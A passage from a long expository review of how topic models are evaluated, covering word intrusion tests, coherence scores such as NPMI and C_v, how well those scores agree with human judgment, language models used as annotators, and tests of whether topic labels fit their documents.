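| inc, 6mo, earns, otc, rev, qtr, 9mo, nyse | 1.60 | 77% |

### Sensible topics that fail and poor topics that pass

The second and third rows of the table are sensible topics that match death notices and real estate listings, two common kinds of text in the newspaper. Someone who knows the newspaper might recognize them, but a person who sees six shuffled words may well decide that "taxes" does not belong with "bedroom" and "bath".

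The last row comes from company earnings reports, which are full of abbreviations that many people do not know. People may have found the intruder only because it looked like an ordinary word, and then rated the topic low because they could not tell what it was about.

Hoyle and colleagues asked people whether they knew the words in each question. People knew the words more than 90 percent of the time for LDA topics, but only 70 percent for one neural topic model. That model's scores rose substantially when the researchers dropped answers from people who did not know the words. A low score may therefore reflect the reader's vocabulary more than the topic. Chang and colleagues avoided part of this problem by removing names, but this made their topics less like those that historians or journalists read.

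Poor topics can also pass the word intrusion test. Mimno and colleagues describe "chained" topics, in which one word links two separate subjects. In a list beginning "acids, fatty, nucleic", "acids" links the products of fat breakdown to the building blocks of DNA. They ran word intrusion with ten further experts, using intruders picked at random from the collection. Eight of the ten spotted the intruder, "virus", in a chained topic that mixed cannabinoids with an unrelated receptor.

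Good topics generally scored high, but bad ones scored anywhere from low to high. The number of words the model assigned to a topic was a better predictor of whether experts would call it bad than intrusion scores were.

Morstatter and Liu (2016) point out in *A Novel Measure for Coherence in Statistical Topic Models* that word intrusion shows that the intruder is far from the topic's words, but not that those words are close to one another. They asked people to pick two words that did not belong. If the five real words fit together, people have no good second choice, so their second picks should scatter. If one real word is out of place, most people should pick it second.

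The list "canada, canadian, north, ontario, http" had perfect precision (1.0), since everyone noticed the intruder "shipping". It scored only 0.202 on the new measure, where 1 means people's picks were evenly scattered. The list "film, series, show, television, films" scored 1.0 on both measures. Across 185 LDA topics, the two measures had a rank correlation of only 0.09.

A topic's score is also less reliable when fewer people take the test. If 80 percent of all readers would spot a topic's intruder, the score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 8), or about 0.14, with eight people and about 0.10 with fifteen. Hoyle and colleagues calculated that comparing models reliably takes at least fifteen people per topic, so the eight in the 2009 study were too few. This is a bigger problem for judging single topics than for averages over 50 or more. Lau and colleagues add that the eight people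 saw slightly different sets of words for the same topic, so its score also combines results from several versions of the test.

Ratings and word intrusion don't show whether a model has two topics about the same thing, because people judge each topic separately. Prouteau and colleagues designed a test for this called topic word mixing. People see eight words and say whether they come from one topic or two. Half of the puzzles use the top eight words of a single topic, and the other half use the top four words from each of two similar topics.

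Ten philosophy undergraduates took part, five on each test. The five who did the mixing test agreed with each other much less than the five who did the word intrusion test. Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.270 for mixing and 0.688 for intrusion. Top2Vec, an embedding clustering method, ranked last of the six methods on intrusion and first on mixing.

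## Do automatic coherence scores agree with human judgment?

Word intrusion and rating tests need new readers whenever a model changes. Hoyle and colleagues paid $2,084.91 for surveys on 300 topics, about $7 per topic. They also tried 164 settings for each kind of topic model. At that rate, asking people to judge 50 topics from every setting would have cost about $57,000 for one kind of model on one collection.

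Developers therefore turned to coherence scores, which a computer calculates from word counts. Newman and colleagues proposed scoring coherence automatically in 2010, inspired by machine translation, where automatic scores that tracked human judgment had let researchers test systems on a large scale. The common scores all assume that words that belong together appear near each other more often than chance would predict.

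### Normalized pointwise mutual information

The most common score is normalized pointwise mutual information, or NPMI. A program slides a window, usually ten words wide, over a large reference collection such as Wikipedia. It counts how many windows contain each word and how many contain each pair. For two words, the score is

NPMI(w₁, w₂) = log [ P(w₁, w₂) / (P(w₁) · P(w₂)) ] / −log P(w₁, w₂),

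where P(w₁) is the share of windows that contain the first word and P(w₁, w₂) is the share that contain both.

Suppose "doctor" appears in 2 percent of windows, "patient" in 1 percent, and both together in 0.2 percent. If the words were unrelated, they would appear together in 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 of windows, or 0.02 percent. The actual rate is ten times that, so the top of the fraction is log 10, or 2.30. The bottom is −log 0.002, or 6.21, which makes the score about 0.37. Two words that only appear together score 1, unrelated words score 0, and words that never appear together score −1. A topic's score is the average over all pairs of its top words, which is 45 pairs for ten words.

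Newman and colleagues used only the numerator of NPMI, pointwise mutual information (PMI), which favors rare words. Two words that always appear together have a PMI of log 50, or 3.9, if they appear in 2 percent of windows, and log 10,000, or 9.2, if they appear in only 0.01 percent. Their NPMI is 1 in both cases.

Lau and colleagues introduced the division to correct this bias in topic scores. Their raters gave the highest rating to both "album, band, music, release, song" and "cell, hormone, insulin, muscle, receptor". On a scale from 0 to 1, the music topic scored 0.37 with PMI and the biology topic scored 0.61, because "album" is about eleven times as common as "cell" in the reference text. With NPMI, they scored 0.56 and 0.59.

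### UMass and C_v

The UMass score comes from Mimno and colleagues. For each pair of top words, it finds what share of the documents containing the higher-ranked word also contain the other word, then takes the logarithm. If the figures above were shares of documents and "doctor" ranked higher, the pair would score log(0.002/0.02), or −2.30. The best possible score is 0. UMass uses counts from the documents the model was fitted to, so it needs no outside reference collection.

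Scores that compare two words directly can miss a relation between words that seldom appear together. Röder, Both and Hinneburg (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Topic Coherence Measures*, give the example of two competing car brands. Writers rarely mention both brands in one document, but both occur near words such as "road" and "speed".

The C_v score uses such indirect links. It first lists each top word's NPMI with every top word, including itself, using a window of 110 words. It then sums these lists to get one list for the whole topic. The score is the average cosine similarity between each word's list and the topic's list.

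C_v scores are easy to misread because they include each word's NPMI with itself, which is always 1. If a topic's ten words were unrelated, each word's list of NPMI scores would contain one 1 and nine 0s, and the topic's list, which is the sum of those lists, would be ten 1s. The cosine similarity between each word's list and the topic's list would be 1/√10, or about 0.32. A C_v of 0.32 can therefore describe a topic with no theme, whereas an NPMI of 0.32 suggests a strong one.

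### The early validations

Newman and colleagues compared their nine raters' judgments with scores from many automatic methods, including ones based on a dictionary-like database and on Google searches. The best method overall was PMI with counts from Wikipedia. Its rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.78 for news topics and 0.77 for book topics, almost as high as the agreement among the raters. Counting topic words in the titles of Google results did slightly better on news (0.80) but much worse on books (0.51).

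In 2014, Lau and colleagues compared the scores with the ratings they had collected for the 2009 topics, first using the averages for each model and then topic by topic. The table gives the correlations for scores based on counts from the same kind of text as the topics.

| Score | Nine models, Wikipedia | Nine models, *New York Times* | Single topics, Wikipedia | Single topics, *New York Times* |
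|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPMI | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| PMI | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Log conditional probability, the core of UMass | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| One rater against the average of the others | – | – | 0.62 | 0.63 |

For single topics, NPMI agreed with the average human rating at least as well as one additional human rater did. For whole models, the correlations look close to perfect, but each is calculated from nine data points. The nine Wikipedia models came from only three kinds of model, and even if they were independent, a correlation of 0.90 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.60 to 0.98.

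Röder and colleagues divided coherence scores into four interchangeable parts: how to pair the words, how to count them, how to compare a pair, and how to combine the results. They tested combinations of these parts against all the public human ratings they could find, and some new combinations matched the ratings better than existing scores did.

Coherence scores matched human judgment less closely when people chose which topic each word in a text belongs to. *Automatic Evaluation of Local Topic Quality* (2019) found only a moderate link, with coherence accounting for 38 to 49 percent of the variation in how well people and models agreed on these choices.

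By then, NPMI had become the usual way to compare topic models. The evidence supporting NPMI came from classical models, but developers were using the metric to argue that neural models outperformed the classical ones.

### Forty papers without a human evaluation

Hoyle and colleagues examined 40 papers on neural topic models, drawn from an existing survey. All 40 claimed better coherence than earlier models, but none included a systematic human evaluation. Of the 36 that reported an automatic coherence score, 26 used NPMI, but only 10 of the 36 made clear which reference collection they used for the counts. Several papers counted word pairs across whole documents, a version of NPMI that nobody had checked against human judgment.

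Only five papers clearly tuned all the models they compared. A new model can look better than LDA if its developers tuned it but left LDA at its default settings. Only eleven papers reported several runs or a test of statistical significance.

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that a score checked on LDA works for neural models. Many neural topic models use word embeddings, and common embedding methods implicitly factorize a table of PMI values. A model that uses such embeddings could therefore produce word lists with high NPMI without describing the documents well. Hoyle and colleagues asked whether coherence scores are subject to Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being good when people make it their target.

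### A clear winner by the scores but not by people

To test this, Hoyle and colleagues fitted three models to about 28,500 Wikipedia articles and about 273,100 *New York Times* articles, preparing the text in the same way for each:

- LDA, in a widely used implementation called Mallet.
- Dirichlet-VAE, a neural model whose structure is close to LDA's, except that the word weights in a topic need not form a probability distribution.
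- The Embedded Topic Model, a neural model that uses word embeddings.

Each model had 50 topics per collection. The researchers gave all three the same number of tuning attempts and kept the version with the highest NPMI. At least fifteen people then judged each topic on each of the two tests, word intrusion and rating.

Dirichlet-VAE clearly had the highest NPMI, and LDA was clearly second. On Wikipedia, the average NPMI for the top five words was 0.256 for Dirichlet-VAE and 0.156 for LDA. Human judgments did not rank the models as clearly. Dirichlet-VAE did better on word intrusion, while LDA did better on ratings, and the averages were close together, at 0.7 to 0.8 for intrusion and 2.5 to 2.8 out of 3 for ratings.

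For single topics, the rank correlation between the scores and human judgment ranged from 0.27 to 0.48, depending on the score, the test and the reference collection. This range excludes counts from a small held-out sample, which gave lower correlations. PMI and UMass had low correlations. Wikipedia was usually the best reference collection, even for topics from the *New York Times*, although Lau and colleagues had found that text of the same kind worked best.

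A low correlation for single topics might not matter if the scores still ranked whole models correctly. Hoyle and colleagues checked this by drawing two random sets of 50 topics from the 150 that the three models had produced for a collection. They treated each set as the output of a separate model and tested whether the automatic scores differed significantly between the sets, then whether human judgments favored the same set. They repeated this 1,000 times for each combination of score, human test, training collection and reference collection.

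The best combination of score and human judgment was C_v with human ratings. The ratings did not support 19 percent of the significant differences in C_v (the false discovery rate), so researchers who rely on this score would be wrong about roughly one in five of the improvements they report. In 36 percent of the cases where C_v showed no difference, the ratings did show one.

The best case was also unusual, since the false discovery rate was at least 30 percent in 30 of the 36 combinations and never below 31 percent for NPMI. These rates come from mixing topics from three models, so they may not apply exactly to a comparison of two real models.

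### Why unfamiliar words score well

NPMI and C_v coherence scores tended to be lower when more people said they knew a topic's words, with a correlation of −0.29.

The cause lies in how the scores work. Technical words appear in few places and usually in each other's company, so their NPMI is high. Common words such as "city" and "state" appear in all kinds of articles, which lowers their NPMI with any particular partner. Three of the *New York Times* topics shown earlier, together with a new one, show the effect:

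| Some of the topic's top words | NPMI | Average rating (1 to 3) | People who found the intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| inc, 6mo, earns, otc, rev, qtr | 0.56 | 1.60 | 77% |
| condolences, mourns, heartfelt, deepest, esteemed | 0.38 | 2.60 | 23% |
| medicaid, medicare, hospitals, welfare, uninsured, patients | 0.13 | 2.80 | 96% |
| city, mayor, state, officials, county, governor | 0.09 | 2.53 | 100% |

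Hoyle and colleagues picked these examples because the scores and people disagreed so much, so they exaggerate the typical gap.

Dirichlet-VAE produced many narrow topics of this kind. One of its Wikipedia topics began "spore, basidia, spores, mycologist, hyphae" and had an NPMI of 0.456. Its average rating was 2.6 among people who knew the words and 2.1 among people who didn't. A specialist in fungi could reasonably prefer it to a vague topic with familiar words. The high NPMI fairly reflects how strongly the words are associated in text, but it doesn't measure which readers will understand them.

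Unfamiliar words explain only part of the disagreement. When the researchers dropped answers from people who did not know the words, the correlations rose to as much as 0.59, but the best false discovery rate fell only from 19 to 16 percent.

Tuning on NPMI may also have affected the comparison, because picking the version of each model with the highest NPMI favors settings that produce rare, tightly linked words. Dirichlet-VAE might have scored better with people if the researchers had tuned it on human ratings, but that would have been too expensive.

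### Topics that experts could not label

Researchers name topics and use the names in arguments, which is different from judging how coherent a list of words is. *Topic Model or Topic Twaddle?* (Doogan and Buntine, 2021) tested this difference directly on 123,629 tweets about Australian politics, which were full of slang and abbreviations. It compared LDA with MetaLDA, a variant designed for short texts that uses word embeddings.

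Four experts on the subject saw the top ten words of each topic and wrote a label, or "NA" if they could not think of one, for a total of 3,120 responses. If coherence measures interpretability, more of the experts should be able to label high-scoring topics. But none of the coherence scores correlated significantly with the number of experts who could label a topic or with how often the experts agreed on the label.

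For example, LDA produced the topic "red, wear, flag, blue, gold, black, tape, tie, green, iron". Its NPMI was the ninth highest of 60, but the experts could not label it. The high score is unsurprising because many of the words are colors, which occur together in all sorts of text.

With only four experts, a topic's count ranges from 0 to 4, which makes a weak correlation hard to detect. The scores may therefore still be useful for tweets, but the lack of correlation shows that they can't replace asking people to write labels.

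The scores also gave conflicting results about which model was best and how many topics to use. For the version of the collection without hashtags or mentions, average NPMI peaked at 60 topics with counts from Wikipedia and at 10 with counts from Australian news articles. C_v peaked at 50 topics for LDA and 200 for MetaLDA. LDA beat MetaLDA on NPMI averaged over all topics, because MetaLDA produced some very small topics that lowered its average. MetaLDA beat LDA when Doogan and Buntine averaged only the best-scoring half of the topics. An author could therefore support either model by choosing the score, the reference collection and the averaging method.

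A label can also fit a topic's top words but not its documents. The experts labeled "law, bill, power, gun, democracy, control, freedom, rule, protect, legislation" as "Gun control", but the tweets in that topic were about a law on foreign interference. Coherence scores evaluate only the words, so they cannot detect this mismatch. Evaluations such as *ProxAnn* (2025) address the problem by having people judge documents.

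### Six models of philosophy journals

Prouteau and colleagues also compared scores with people's answers for their philosophy of science articles, which eight journals published between 1931 and 2017. Their students made nearly 4,000 judgments of the six kinds of topic model, each fitted with about 10, 25 and 50 topics. Besides LDA, BERTopic and Top2Vec, these were:

- non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which splits a table of word weights into two smaller tables without negative numbers;
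- CFMF, which clusters documents by their words and picks the words that best mark each cluster;
- CFMF-emb, which does the same with document embeddings.

| Model | C_v with 10 to 50 topics | Rank by C_v | Rank by word intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top2Vec | 0.72 to 0.80 | 1 | 6 |
| CFMF | 0.69 to 0.72 | 2 | 5 |
| CFMF-emb | 0.67 to 0.70 | 3 | 2 |
| NMF | 0.59 to 0.67 | 4 | 3 |
| BERTopic | 0.52 to 0.62 | 5 | 1 |
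| LDA | 0.47 to 0.55 | 6 | 4 |

People found the intruder 90 percent of the time in BERTopic's lists and 69 percent of the time in Top2Vec's, although Top2Vec had a much higher C_v. Across the six models, the rank correlation between C_v and human intruder detection is −0.6. With so few models, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance, and Prouteau and colleagues warn that their confidence intervals are wide. The result is weak evidence that C_v is misleading in general, but C_v would have been a poor guide for choosing a model for these journals.

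Prouteau and colleagues suspect that counts from a specialized collection miss the wider knowledge that readers bring to a word list, so they suggest scores based on large pretrained embeddings instead. Hoyle and colleagues found that Wikipedia was the best reference collection even for newspaper topics, which is consistent with that suspicion.

Automatic scores did better at measuring whether topics differ from one another. The usual measure is topic diversity, the number of distinct words in all the topics' top-word lists divided by the total number of entries in those lists. With 50 topics of ten words each, LDA's diversity of 0.66 would mean 330 distinct words among 500 entries. Top2Vec's diversity was between 0.98 and 1.00.

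Diversity scores only count repeated words, so two topics about the same subject can look distinct if they use different vocabulary. Topic word mixing, which asks people whether a set of words comes from one topic or two, was the first human check on diversity. Top2Vec came first on both measures, but the two only partly agreed. CFMF had higher diversity than CFMF-emb, but students were better at telling CFMF-emb's topics apart.

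Prouteau and colleagues printed half of the words in each mixing puzzle in bold, and in mixed lists the bold words all came from one topic. The students therefore did not have to sort the words into groups, but the test may be easier than the task of a researcher who faces two overlapping topics without this help.

### Language models as judges

Researchers can give the human tests to a language model. Lau and colleagues had already automated word intrusion in 2014 by training a small statistical model to spot intruders from word counts. For single topics, the model's results correlated with human precision at about 0.6, compared with about 0.75 between two groups of people.

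Stammbach and colleagues proposed using large language models for both tests in 2023. According to *Similar but Not Redundant* (2026), they found that the models' ratings agreed with people's better than the conventional scores did, and that the models found intruders almost as often as people did. The method has since become common. *S2WTM* (2025) introduces a neural topic model and uses a language model to rate topics from 1 to 3 and to find intruders in 20 topics per topic model. The new model scored best on both tests. *Similar but Not Redundant* reports language-model tests alongside NPMI, C_v and UMass, which it notes are still widely used despite their known limits.

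Other evidence suggests that a language model's ratings can miss differences that matter to readers. *Objectifying the Subjective* (2025) repeated the rating procedure on topics that users had also interpreted. Four topics, about students, freedom, women and Russia, all received the rating "very related", but users interpreted them differently. The scale had only three points, though, so a human rater might also have given all four topics the same rating.

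Language models also have much larger vocabularies than most readers. A model would probably identify "basidia" and "hyphae" as parts of a fungus and rate the topic highly, as a mycologist would. Such ratings suit a tool for specialists but are misleading as evidence that ordinary readers can understand the topics. Comparing a language model's ratings with human ratings on a sample of the same topics would cost far less than a full human study.

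### How much a higher coherence score is worth

If a paper claims more interpretable topics based only on a higher coherence score, the claim still needs a human test. The score is most useful for finding word lists with no theme in classical models, where Lau and colleagues found that it agreed with the average reader about as well as a single rater did. It is least useful for ranking models that choose their words in different ways, which is how papers on new topic models mostly use it.

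In Grootendorst's comparison, BERTopic beat LDA on coherence by about 0.11. Dirichlet-VAE and LDA differed by about as much on Wikipedia, where people did not agree on a winner. BERTopic's lead may still be real, since it also beat LDA on word intrusion in the philosophy journals. But BERTopic scored well below Top2Vec on C_v for those journals, even though Top2Vec did worst with people.

Coherence scores are an even weaker guide for comparing topics with hidden units. Researchers can calculate NPMI for the words that most activate a unit, but the score is higher when those words share a subject. A unit that tracks open parentheses would score badly because the words inside parentheses can be about anything, but a person could describe what it does in a few words. A low score is therefore poor evidence that nobody can interpret the unit.

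## Does a topic's label fit the documents assigned to it?

A person who reads a topic's top words and names it "healthcare" is also predicting that documents with a large share of the topic will be about healthcare. Word intrusion, ratings and coherence scores test only whether the words go together. They don't test validity, which is whether the topic measures the concept its label names. Doogan and Buntine's experts found one topic coherent enough to label "Gun control", but its tweets were about foreign interference. An interpretable part of a model is one that people can describe correctly, so topics are interpretable only if their labels also fit their documents.

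Validity matters most when researchers use topics as measurements. Ying, Montgomery and Stewart (2021), in *Topics, Concepts, and Measurement*, fitted topic models to Facebook posts by US senators. One topic's ten most probable words were "health, care, access, affordable, services, coverage, healthcare, medicaid, mental, medicare". None of these words refers to reproduction, but after reading fifty of the topic's posts the researchers named it "Healthcare/Reproductive Rights". The name matters because a finding that female legislators talk more about healthcare means something different from a finding that they talk more about reproductive rights.

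Political scientists seldom show readers how they decided whether a topic's label fits its documents. Ying and colleagues found 20 articles mentioning topic models in three leading journals between January 2018 and January 2021. Nineteen printed word lists, and more than half offered no other evidence of what the topics meant. Only five reported a check designed for their own study. Some researchers may have checked more than they reported, since they often read many documents without saying so in print.

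### Matching labels with senators' posts

Ying and colleagues wanted a test that other researchers could run in an afternoon for less than $60. They picked ten topics about domestic policy and ten about the military and foreign affairs from a model with 100 topics. The researchers wrote a "careful" label for each topic after reading its words and fifty representative posts, and research assistants wrote a "cursory" label from the words alone. The two labels sometimes differed a lot. The assistants used "Healthcare" for a topic the researchers labeled "Obamacare/Tax Policy", and "Working Class" for one the researchers labeled "Equal Pay for Women".

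Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then read a post on domestic policy and saw four labels. In one task, three labels came from the post's three largest topics, and workers had to find the label that did not belong. In the other, one label came from the post's largest topic, and workers had to pick the label that best described the post. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time in either task.

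| Task | Where the wrong labels came from | Careful labels | Cursory labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the label that does not belong | Domestic topics | 70.3% | 49.0% |
| Find the label that does not belong | Military and foreign topics | 92.8% | 93.9% |
| Pick the best label | Domestic topics | 78.8% | 71.7% |
| Pick the best label | Military and foreign topics | 96.4% | 91.8% |

Labels based on words alone were good enough to tell a post about domestic policy from one about the military, but much worse for separating similar subjects, such as drug abuse and healthcare. Even with the careful labels, workers were wrong about three times in ten on the harder version of the first task. Accuracy across all 100 topics is probably lower, because the researchers chose topics that they all found coherent and had labeled most consistently.

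In *The interpretation of topic models for scholarly analysis* (2022), Gillings and Hardie fitted two models to one collection, one with common words such as "the" and one without. They labeled the topics both by close reading of sample texts and by "eyeballing", their term for the usual practice of looking quickly and unsystematically at the top words. Eyeballing gave incomplete or incorrect labels. The labels also depended heavily on what the analyst already knew about the subject. The experiment with senators' posts supports their criticism when the distinctions between topics are fine, but it also suggests that eyeballing is adequate for sorting documents into broad categories.

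Agreement between two people who eyeball the same list is weak evidence that they are right. Gillings and Jaworska (2025), in *How humans and machines identify discourse topics*, fitted ten topics to ten corporate sustainability reports and had pairs of analysts label them. They scored each pair of labels from 1 (the same or nearly so) to 3 (quite different):

- Two chatbots, ChatGPT 4 and Claude 3.5, saw only the word lists. Their average score was 1.3.
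- Two people who saw only the word lists averaged 1.7.
- Two people who also looked up 100 passages for every word averaged 2.1.

Labels diverged most when the analysts had the most context. This may be partly because the passages came from the whole collection rather than from the topic in question. With two analysts per method, the pattern could also be due to chance. It still illustrates the general risk that people who see only ten words may agree because they all make the same guess.

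### Naming a category and applying it to new documents

*ProxAnn* gets around this problem by having annotators use their own label on documents they have not seen. The procedure imitates qualitative content analysis, in which researchers read some texts, work out categories and then sort further texts into them. It has three steps:

1. **Label.** An annotator sees 15 top words and seven documents from one topic and writes a name for the category. The documents come from throughout the upper range of the topic, because the few highest-ranking ones can suggest too narrow a category, such as "banning AR-15s" for a topic about gun control.
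2. **Fit.** The annotator sees seven more documents, whose shares of the topic range from high to low, and scores how well each one fits the category, from 1 to 5.
3. **Rank.** The annotator sorts the same seven documents from most to least representative.

The researchers applied this procedure to LDA, BERTopic and a contextualized topic model (a neural topic model that adds sentence embeddings to the word counts). They fitted each model to 14,000 Wikipedia articles and to summaries of 32,000 bills from the US Congress, and sampled eight topics per model from each collection. At least four people judged each topic, although the researchers later excluded some for carelessness. Each person judged only one topic.

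The researchers measured agreement between annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which is

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For comparison, the researchers also built six groups of Wikipedia articles using their true category labels. If people had disagreed about those groups, it would have meant the task itself was flawed.

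| Collection | Model | Alpha, fit step | Alpha, rank step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | LDA | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Wikipedia | Contextualized topic model | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Wikipedia | BERTopic | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| US bills | LDA | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| US bills | Contextualized topic model | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| US bills | BERTopic | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Wikipedia | Groups built from true labels | 0.80 | 0.86 |

People agreed almost as well about LDA's Wikipedia topics as about the true categories. One LDA topic began "season game games home runs", and two annotators named it "Professional baseball players" and "American professional baseball players". Topics from bills were harder to name consistently. For an LDA topic that began "act consumer credit employee card", the names included "Individual Protection Laws" and "Proposed employee protections". People using these two names would sort new bills differently.

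The researchers warn against ranking models by alpha, which depends on how many of the sampled documents fit the category as well as on how clear the category is. Suppose two people say yes or no to each of seven documents and disagree about one. If they both say yes to the other six, 13 of the 14 answers are yes. Chance alone would produce that much disagreement, so alpha is 0, even though they agreed on 86 percent of the documents. If they both say yes to three and no to three, the same single disagreement gives an alpha of 0.73. In a pilot study with six other Wikipedia topics per model, the contextualized topic model had a slightly higher alpha than LDA on the fit step, 0.64 against 0.59.

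A better test of the models is whether documents that people find more relevant also have a larger share of the topic. The researchers measured this with Kendall's tau, which is the proportion of document pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the proportion they put in opposite orders. Seven documents make 21 pairs, so a tau of 0.5 means the rankings agree on about 16 of them. LDA's shares agreed most with human judgment, followed by the contextualized topic model's and then BERTopic's. Several BERTopic topics had a negative tau, meaning people tended to find documents with a larger share less relevant.

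BERTopic tended to do better on a simpler question: whether the documents people scored 4 or 5 for a topic were the same ones that had it as their main topic. This is probably because BERTopic is a clustering method, and it could be a reasonable choice for a researcher who only needs to sort documents. For measuring how much of each document concerns a subject, LDA did at least as well as the newer methods, although eight topics per model is a small sample.

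When people agreed with each other but not with the model, the cause was usually a flaw in the model. BERTopic left relevant documents out of a topic because it had placed them elsewhere. LDA sometimes assigned a document entirely to one topic because no other topic fit better.

### Language models in place of annotators

The researchers also had six language models from 2024 and 2025 follow the same steps, and measured the probability that a model's answers were at least as close to the other annotators' answers as a randomly chosen person's were. For the scores given to single documents, this probability was 0.56 for GPT-4o mini on Wikipedia and 0.65 on the bills. It was between 0.52 and 0.67 for four of the other models, but 0.22 and 0.30 for the smallest, Llama-3.1-8B. The significance test used with this measure allows a small margin in the language model's favor.

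Ranking whole topics from good to bad was harder. NPMI, the standard coherence score, had almost no relation to how closely a topic's shares matched people's fit scores, with a tau of −0.15 on Wikipedia and 0.01 on the bills. The language models' scores had taus of 0.19 to 0.48 on Wikipedia and 0.12 to 0.34 on the bills. For comparison, one person's ranking of the topics matched that of the other annotators with a tau of only 0.41 on Wikipedia and 0.09 on the bills.

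A language model in this role replaces one annotator, so its answers can't show whether several people would understand a topic differently, which is the clearest sign of a poor topic.

### Topics that change meaning across a collection

A label may fit only some of a topic's documents. In Schmidt's map of ships' voyages, for example, one topic combined Atlantic shipping with Pacific whaling. Content analysts can catch many such topics by reading documents from different parts of the topic. In *ProxAnn*, the topics people disagreed on most tended to be too broad or to have several themes.

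Changes in a topic's documents over time are harder to notice. In *Words Alone*, Schmidt points out that scholars like to plot a topic's share by year, which makes sense only if the topic means the same thing throughout. To check this, he split the topics from a literary studies journal by date. One topic that a reader would probably have labeled "Jewish fiction" drew on James Joyce's *Ulysses* and nineteenth-century Russian novelists before 1994, but was much more about the Arab world afterwards. A historian who plotted it could mistake this change for a shift in the profession's political sympathies. That topic was among the twelve worst by one measure, but a random sample of twelve also contained some changes. One topic about Italy relied heavily on the British Museum before 1924 and on Dante and Petrarch afterwards.

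The label tests above don't show how common this is. The senators' posts and the bills each cover only about ten years, and neither study compared old documents with new ones. A researcher who wants to plot a topic over a century could run the same tests separately on early and late documents.

Schmidt objected to historians presenting topics as evidence, since most readers cannot check how the model produced them. Someone who knows Turkish history can explain why a chart of the word "Istanbul" rises around 1930, but few people can say what went wrong in a topic model. He did not reject topic models altogether. When people use them to browse a library, a misfiled document does little harm, because the reader skips it.

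### Do topic models find topics at all?

Shadrova (2021), in *Topic models do not model topics*, raises the more basic objection that a topic in the scholarly sense is not something in the text that an algorithm could extract. Her example is a one-line story in which a king dies and a queen dies after him. A linguist might say its topics are the King and then the Queen, a literary scholar might say its theme is grief, and a social scientist might classify it under death or royalty. Each builds the category from the question they are asking. Word counts can also mislead, since "The Queen of Narnia stepped down" and "The Queen of England stepped down" have almost the same wording but belong to different genres.

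If topics are only bundles of words, people who name them may be seeing patterns that aren't there, like animals in clouds. Shadrova calls this apophenia and thinks topic models make researchers especially prone to it. If the names were purely imagined, people would have no way to agree on which new documents fit, and alpha would be near 0. It was 0.71 for LDA on Wikipedia, which partly eases this worry. It was much lower for the bills, so the risk seems greater with specialized texts.

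Scholars might also agree less than these annotators did. *ProxAnn* told annotators to give answers that most other people would agree with, and offered a bonus for matching the others' rankings. That is a sensible way to find out whether a topic has an obvious reading, but a social scientist and a literary scholar with different questions would have less reason to agree, which is Shadrova's point about the King and the Queen.

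She also notes that people name a topic from about ten words, while the model calculates its share of a document from all the words assigned to it. A topic could therefore have a large share of a document that has little to do with the topic's label. *ProxAnn* tested this by comparing topic shares with human judgment. On Wikipedia the two were generally positively related, but annotators agreed with each other more than with the models. Nobody in these studies tested whether a share of 0.4 means twice as much attention to a subject as a share of 0.2. Ying and colleagues point out that researchers who average topic shares or use them in a regression need something like this to be true.

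Another of her objections, that topic models usually ignore rare words, is weaker than it sounds. In one collection of 3,312 German court decisions, a limit of 10,000 words would leave out 82.8 percent of the distinct words, but most of those hardly ever occur. If word frequencies in the decisions were inversely proportional to rank, the 10,000 most frequent words would still make up about 85 percent of the text.

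### Validation for each use

Defenders of topic models mostly reply that topics are an aid to reading and that researchers must check them again for every new purpose. In *What Can Topic Models of PMLA Teach Us About the History of Literary Scholarship?*, Goldstone and Underwood each modeled the same journal that Schmidt used, with different software and numbers of topics, and their results matched only in part. They still concluded that the method reveals trends in literary scholarship that nobody can otherwise see.

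The best checks depend on what a study claims. Ying and colleagues cite an analysis of Senate press releases, which found that senators talked more about issues handled by the committees they chaired. Any sound measure of senators' attention should show this, so the result counts in favor of the topics. Shadrova observes that commercial users get such checks automatically, because customers respond to a bad recommendation. A scholar who publishes a chart of topics gets no response like this and has to design the check.

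This reply weakens the claim that topics are readable by design, because a reader who has to go through fifty documents to name a topic correctly is relying on more than the model. The topic still narrows down which fifty documents to read, which saves a great deal of work in a collection of 163,642 posts.

### People doing content analysis

The most direct way to find out whether topics help people is to have them use topics in a task. In *Improving the TENOR of Labeling*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2024) had 60 people spend an hour sorting congressional bills into categories they made up themselves. Some saw the bills grouped by topic, with keywords, and others saw an unsorted list. In every group, a classifier learned from each person's labels and suggested which bill to label next. The researchers then compared the classifier's sorting with categories that political scientists had agreed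 on.

People who used the contextualized topic model came closest to those categories on all three of the study's measures. Coherence scores would not have predicted this. In an earlier simulation on newsgroup posts, the contextualized topic model gave the best results despite having the lowest average coherence of five models (NPMI of −0.09). The Embedded Topic Model did worst in the simulations despite its high coherence, and LDA did about as well as the other neural models.

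The contextualized topic model's advantage may not carry over to other settings. When several of the same researchers repeated the simulations for a later study, LDA produced the best groupings, ahead of both the contextualized topic model and BERTopic.

That later study also compared topic models with methods built on large language models. Li, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Describe the Haystack without Human Help*, recruited 120 people, half for the bills and half for 2,000 science fiction summaries that a language model had written around 16 chosen themes. People answered questions such as how governments in the US manage land use, first from their own knowledge and then with the help of one of four tools:

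- LDA, with topics shown as keywords.
- TopicGPT, which has a language model propose topics with short descriptions and assign documents to them.
- LLooM, which has a language model pick out key sentences, groups them and has the model summarize each group.
- BASS, the researchers' own tool, in which a language model suggests labels for selected documents and the person accepts, changes or rejects them.

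The researchers also checked how well each tool's groups matched the true categories. The table shows the adjusted Rand index, which measures how often two groupings agree on whether a pair of documents belongs together. It is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for identical groupings.

| Tool | Bills | Topics found | Science fiction | Topics found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDA | 0.27 | 65 (set in advance) | 0.18 | 65 (set in advance) |
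| TopicGPT | 0.23 | 73 | 0.14 | 4 |
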